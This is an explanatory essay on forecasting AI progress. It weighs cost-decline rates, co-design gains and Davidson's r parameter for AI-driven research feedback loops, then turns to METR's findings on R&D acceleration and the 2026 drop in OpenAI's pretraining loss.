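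Forecasts of what customers will pay should use the total fall in price, and 10x a year is a reasonable figure between these estimates. A rate closer to 3x a year is better for forecasting how fast algorithms improve.

Epoch AI's estimate for training is also close to 3x a year, and in 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch's figure measures the cost of training a model, while Gundlach and colleagues studied the cost of running one, and the two costs may fall at different rates.

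### Counting the same gain twice

Patel attributed the 60x to steady improvements in inference. New models come out almost every week, and the main software libraries for running them are updated about twice a week. If he is right, the 60x already includes gains from models, kernels and hardware, as well as any from fitting them to each other. Adding a further hundredfold gain from co-design would then count some of those gains twice.

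Suppose costs fell 10x last year, 2x from shaping models to suit new chips (co-design) and 5x from other gains. A forecaster who predicts another 10x for next year and then doubles it for co-design gets 20x. With other gains still at 5x, that is correct only if co-design contributes 4x next year. If co-design contributes 2x again, the answer is 10x, which the forecaster can reach by extending last year's total or by multiplying 5x by 2x.

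Lu goes further and argues that efficiency gains are what keep progress going at all. He treats the compute in a scaling law, the formula that relates a model's error to computation, as an abstract amount of work. The energy this work takes is

energy = computation ÷ efficiency

With his illustrative exponent, removing 10% of the error that training can still remove takes 5.3 times as much computation. Removing 10% of what is left multiplies the computation by 5.3 again, for a total of 28 times. If efficiency never improved, energy use would rise by the same factors. To keep it constant, engineers would need to double efficiency 2.4 times for each step. On this view, a laboratory that finds a twofold gain in its kernels has achieved part of the improvement needed to stay on the trend.

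Lu's argument explains why a large gain might not show up as faster progress. Suppose yearly improvement in chips slows from 1.3x to 1.1x, while designing models and chips together adds another 1.2x a year. Total progress stays at about 1.3x a year, so someone looking only at the total would miss that co-design had offset the slowdown in chips.

The argument still doesn't rule out a jump above the trend. If joint design produced 100x in a year when older sources of progress still delivered their usual 10x, effective compute would be well above the forecast. To decide whether to add a gain to the trend, a forecaster has to judge what would have happened without it. Price data alone can't show that, and Lu's paper doesn't test it.

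### Can one speedup feed the next?

A speedup could also change the trend by making AI research faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI does more research work, this adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. Davidson works at Forethought, whose estimates of physical limits appear above.

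Many models of this loop depend on a number called r. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) defines r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is 1.5, doubling the inputs eventually gives 1.5 doublings of efficiency.

In the simplest version, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next ones take:

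| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 7.5 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but slows when r is below 1 because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the number of researchers.

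In this model, a one-time gain from chips or kernels has a lasting effect. If better kernels let a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, every later doubling takes half as long as it would have. If r is below 1, each doubling still takes longer than the last, but the first one is shorter.

Measuring r is difficult because growth in computing can make better algorithms look more valuable than they were when researchers found them. In an example Davidson invented, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train its 2026 model. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match that model, so the new methods seem to be about 3.3x as efficient. But part of this gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. If the company had compared the old and new methods at the size of the 2025 run, the gain would have been 2.5x.

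During a feedback loop on fixed hardware, runs could not grow this way, so the smaller figure is correct. The correction lowers r by about a quarter, for example from an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, since companies are likely to compare their methods every few months, before runs have grown much. The correction matters most if the true value of r is close to 1.

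#### Limits on the loop

Research also needs experiments, which take computing time however many AI researchers there are. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that AI lets engineers write code and prepare tests in hours instead of days, but that checking an idea still takes cluster time, power and clean data. He mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold rise in researchers' productivity, while the company's overall progress had about doubled.

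Amdahl's law gives one way to reconcile those figures. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be twice as fast. Even if AI made that 55% infinitely fast, the whole process would be only 2.2 times as fast. The real limit is probably less strict, because researchers with plenty of labour and little computing power can change how they work, for example by designing experiments more carefully and running fewer of them.

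Davidson's view is between these two. He argues that a doubling of the pace of progress, without faster growth in training compute, counts against the idea that extra research labour barely helps. But such a doubling doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace.

Faster kernels and chips relax this limit as well as adding labour. If a training kernel makes test runs twice as fast, the same cluster can run twice as many. A speedup that applies only to inference adds AI researchers but no more experiments of this kind, so it would reach O'Shei's limit sooner. This matters for Patel's claim because OpenAI's Jalapeño and most of the other large gains from joint design are for inference.

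The loop also runs at different speeds in different layers. An AI agent can write a better kernel in hours, and a lab can use it the same week. A better chip takes far longer, even if AI speeds up the design. But a fast loop can still bring only a small gain, like the 1% of Gemini's training time that AlphaEvolve's kernel saved.

#### What Anthropic's progress shows

The most direct evidence on feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most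 of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to improve how a model works through a problem. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, it gained the same speedup OpenAI already had. The two doublings happened at different companies, so they don't multiply into a fourfold speedup for the industry's leading models.

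Epoch AI also found it hard to isolate a cause for the earlier acceleration, because reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing per question all arrived within a few months. Progress didn't accelerate on one of its four measures, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a large body of text, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use.

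The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Researchers average the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

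METR analysed the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how it fitted the trend.

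A loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that efficiency grew seven times as fast. Converting loss into effective compute requires knowing the lowest loss that training could reach, which OpenAI's figures don't show. With Lu's illustrative exponent, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 17 times the computation if training could eventually bring it to zero, and about 1,400 times if it could never fall below 0.5.

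The record also leaves out how much computation each model used. Raschka wrote that he would like to see the same chart plotted against computation. Without those figures, a reader can't separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs, let alone divide the gain among models, kernels and chips.

#### Catching up or speeding up?

The sudden drop has several possible explanations. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and released two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. The company had also acquired far more computing power than its earlier training runs used, so it could quickly start larger ones. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for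 leaving it out.

The earlier figures fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. After such a long flat stretch, a return to the normal rate looks like a dramatic acceleration. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average.

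Another possibility is that AI sped up the research. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to the company's insights about pretraining. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46%. But the loss began to fall faster in February, before most of that improvement, and some of the research behind the faster fall must have been done even earlier.

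Measurement error could also explain some of the change. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed its method of dividing text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures are adjusted for that. If each new token contains more text, it is harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress after GPT-4. That would help explain the flat stretch, but not the drop in 2026.

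The explanations lead to different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks that pretraining could conceivably see an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027. Starting from 0.76, the wait would be:

| Annual fall in loss | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.06 (average since GPT-3.5) | 12 months | 16 months |
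| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |

The rate should soon drop back if OpenAI was catching up, but stay high or rise further if AI research is speeding itself up. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

#### Why other measures show no break

Techkoll reports that two broad measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no matching acceleration. Pretraining is only part of what makes a model useful. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not reflect that stage.

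Three METR researchers have suggested, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so scores can rise while loss stays the same.

If they are right, OpenAI's models first improved mainly through reinforcement learning while pretraining stood still, and pretraining then supplied more of the gain. From Lu's argument, we would expect the index to keep a steady trend while the mix of causes changed. Someone who added the faster fall in loss to the existing trend in capability would expect an acceleration that hasn't appeared in the indices.

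Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. METR found that it also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two curves can't be compared directly, because the companies tested their models on different data. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase has called on Google and other laboratories to publish their figures too.

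Neither OpenAI's record nor METR's analysis of it identifies speedups across chips, kernels and models as the cause of faster progress. They may have contributed, since better chips and kernels make larger training runs possible. To measure their share, OpenAI would have to publish the computation, chip hours and utilisation for each run, and train a smaller model with its 2026 methods at the scale of an older run. That test is close to the comparison Davidson wants AI companies to publish, and it would show how much the methods had improved, separately from the gains due to larger runs.
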